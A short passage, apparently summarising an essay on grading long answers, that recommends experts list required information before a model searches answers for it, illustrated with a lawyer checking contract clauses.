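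Even when grading blind, people find it hard to reduce a long answer to a single verdict, and they often revise their criteria as they see more answers, so the first and last answers in a batch may face different standards. The essay recommends that experts first list the information a good answer must contain, and that a model then search the answers for it. For one of ACD's contract tasks, a lawyer could list the necessary clauses before reading the answer or the verdict. The lawyer would still need to check some of the matches, because a model can report a clause that isn't there.
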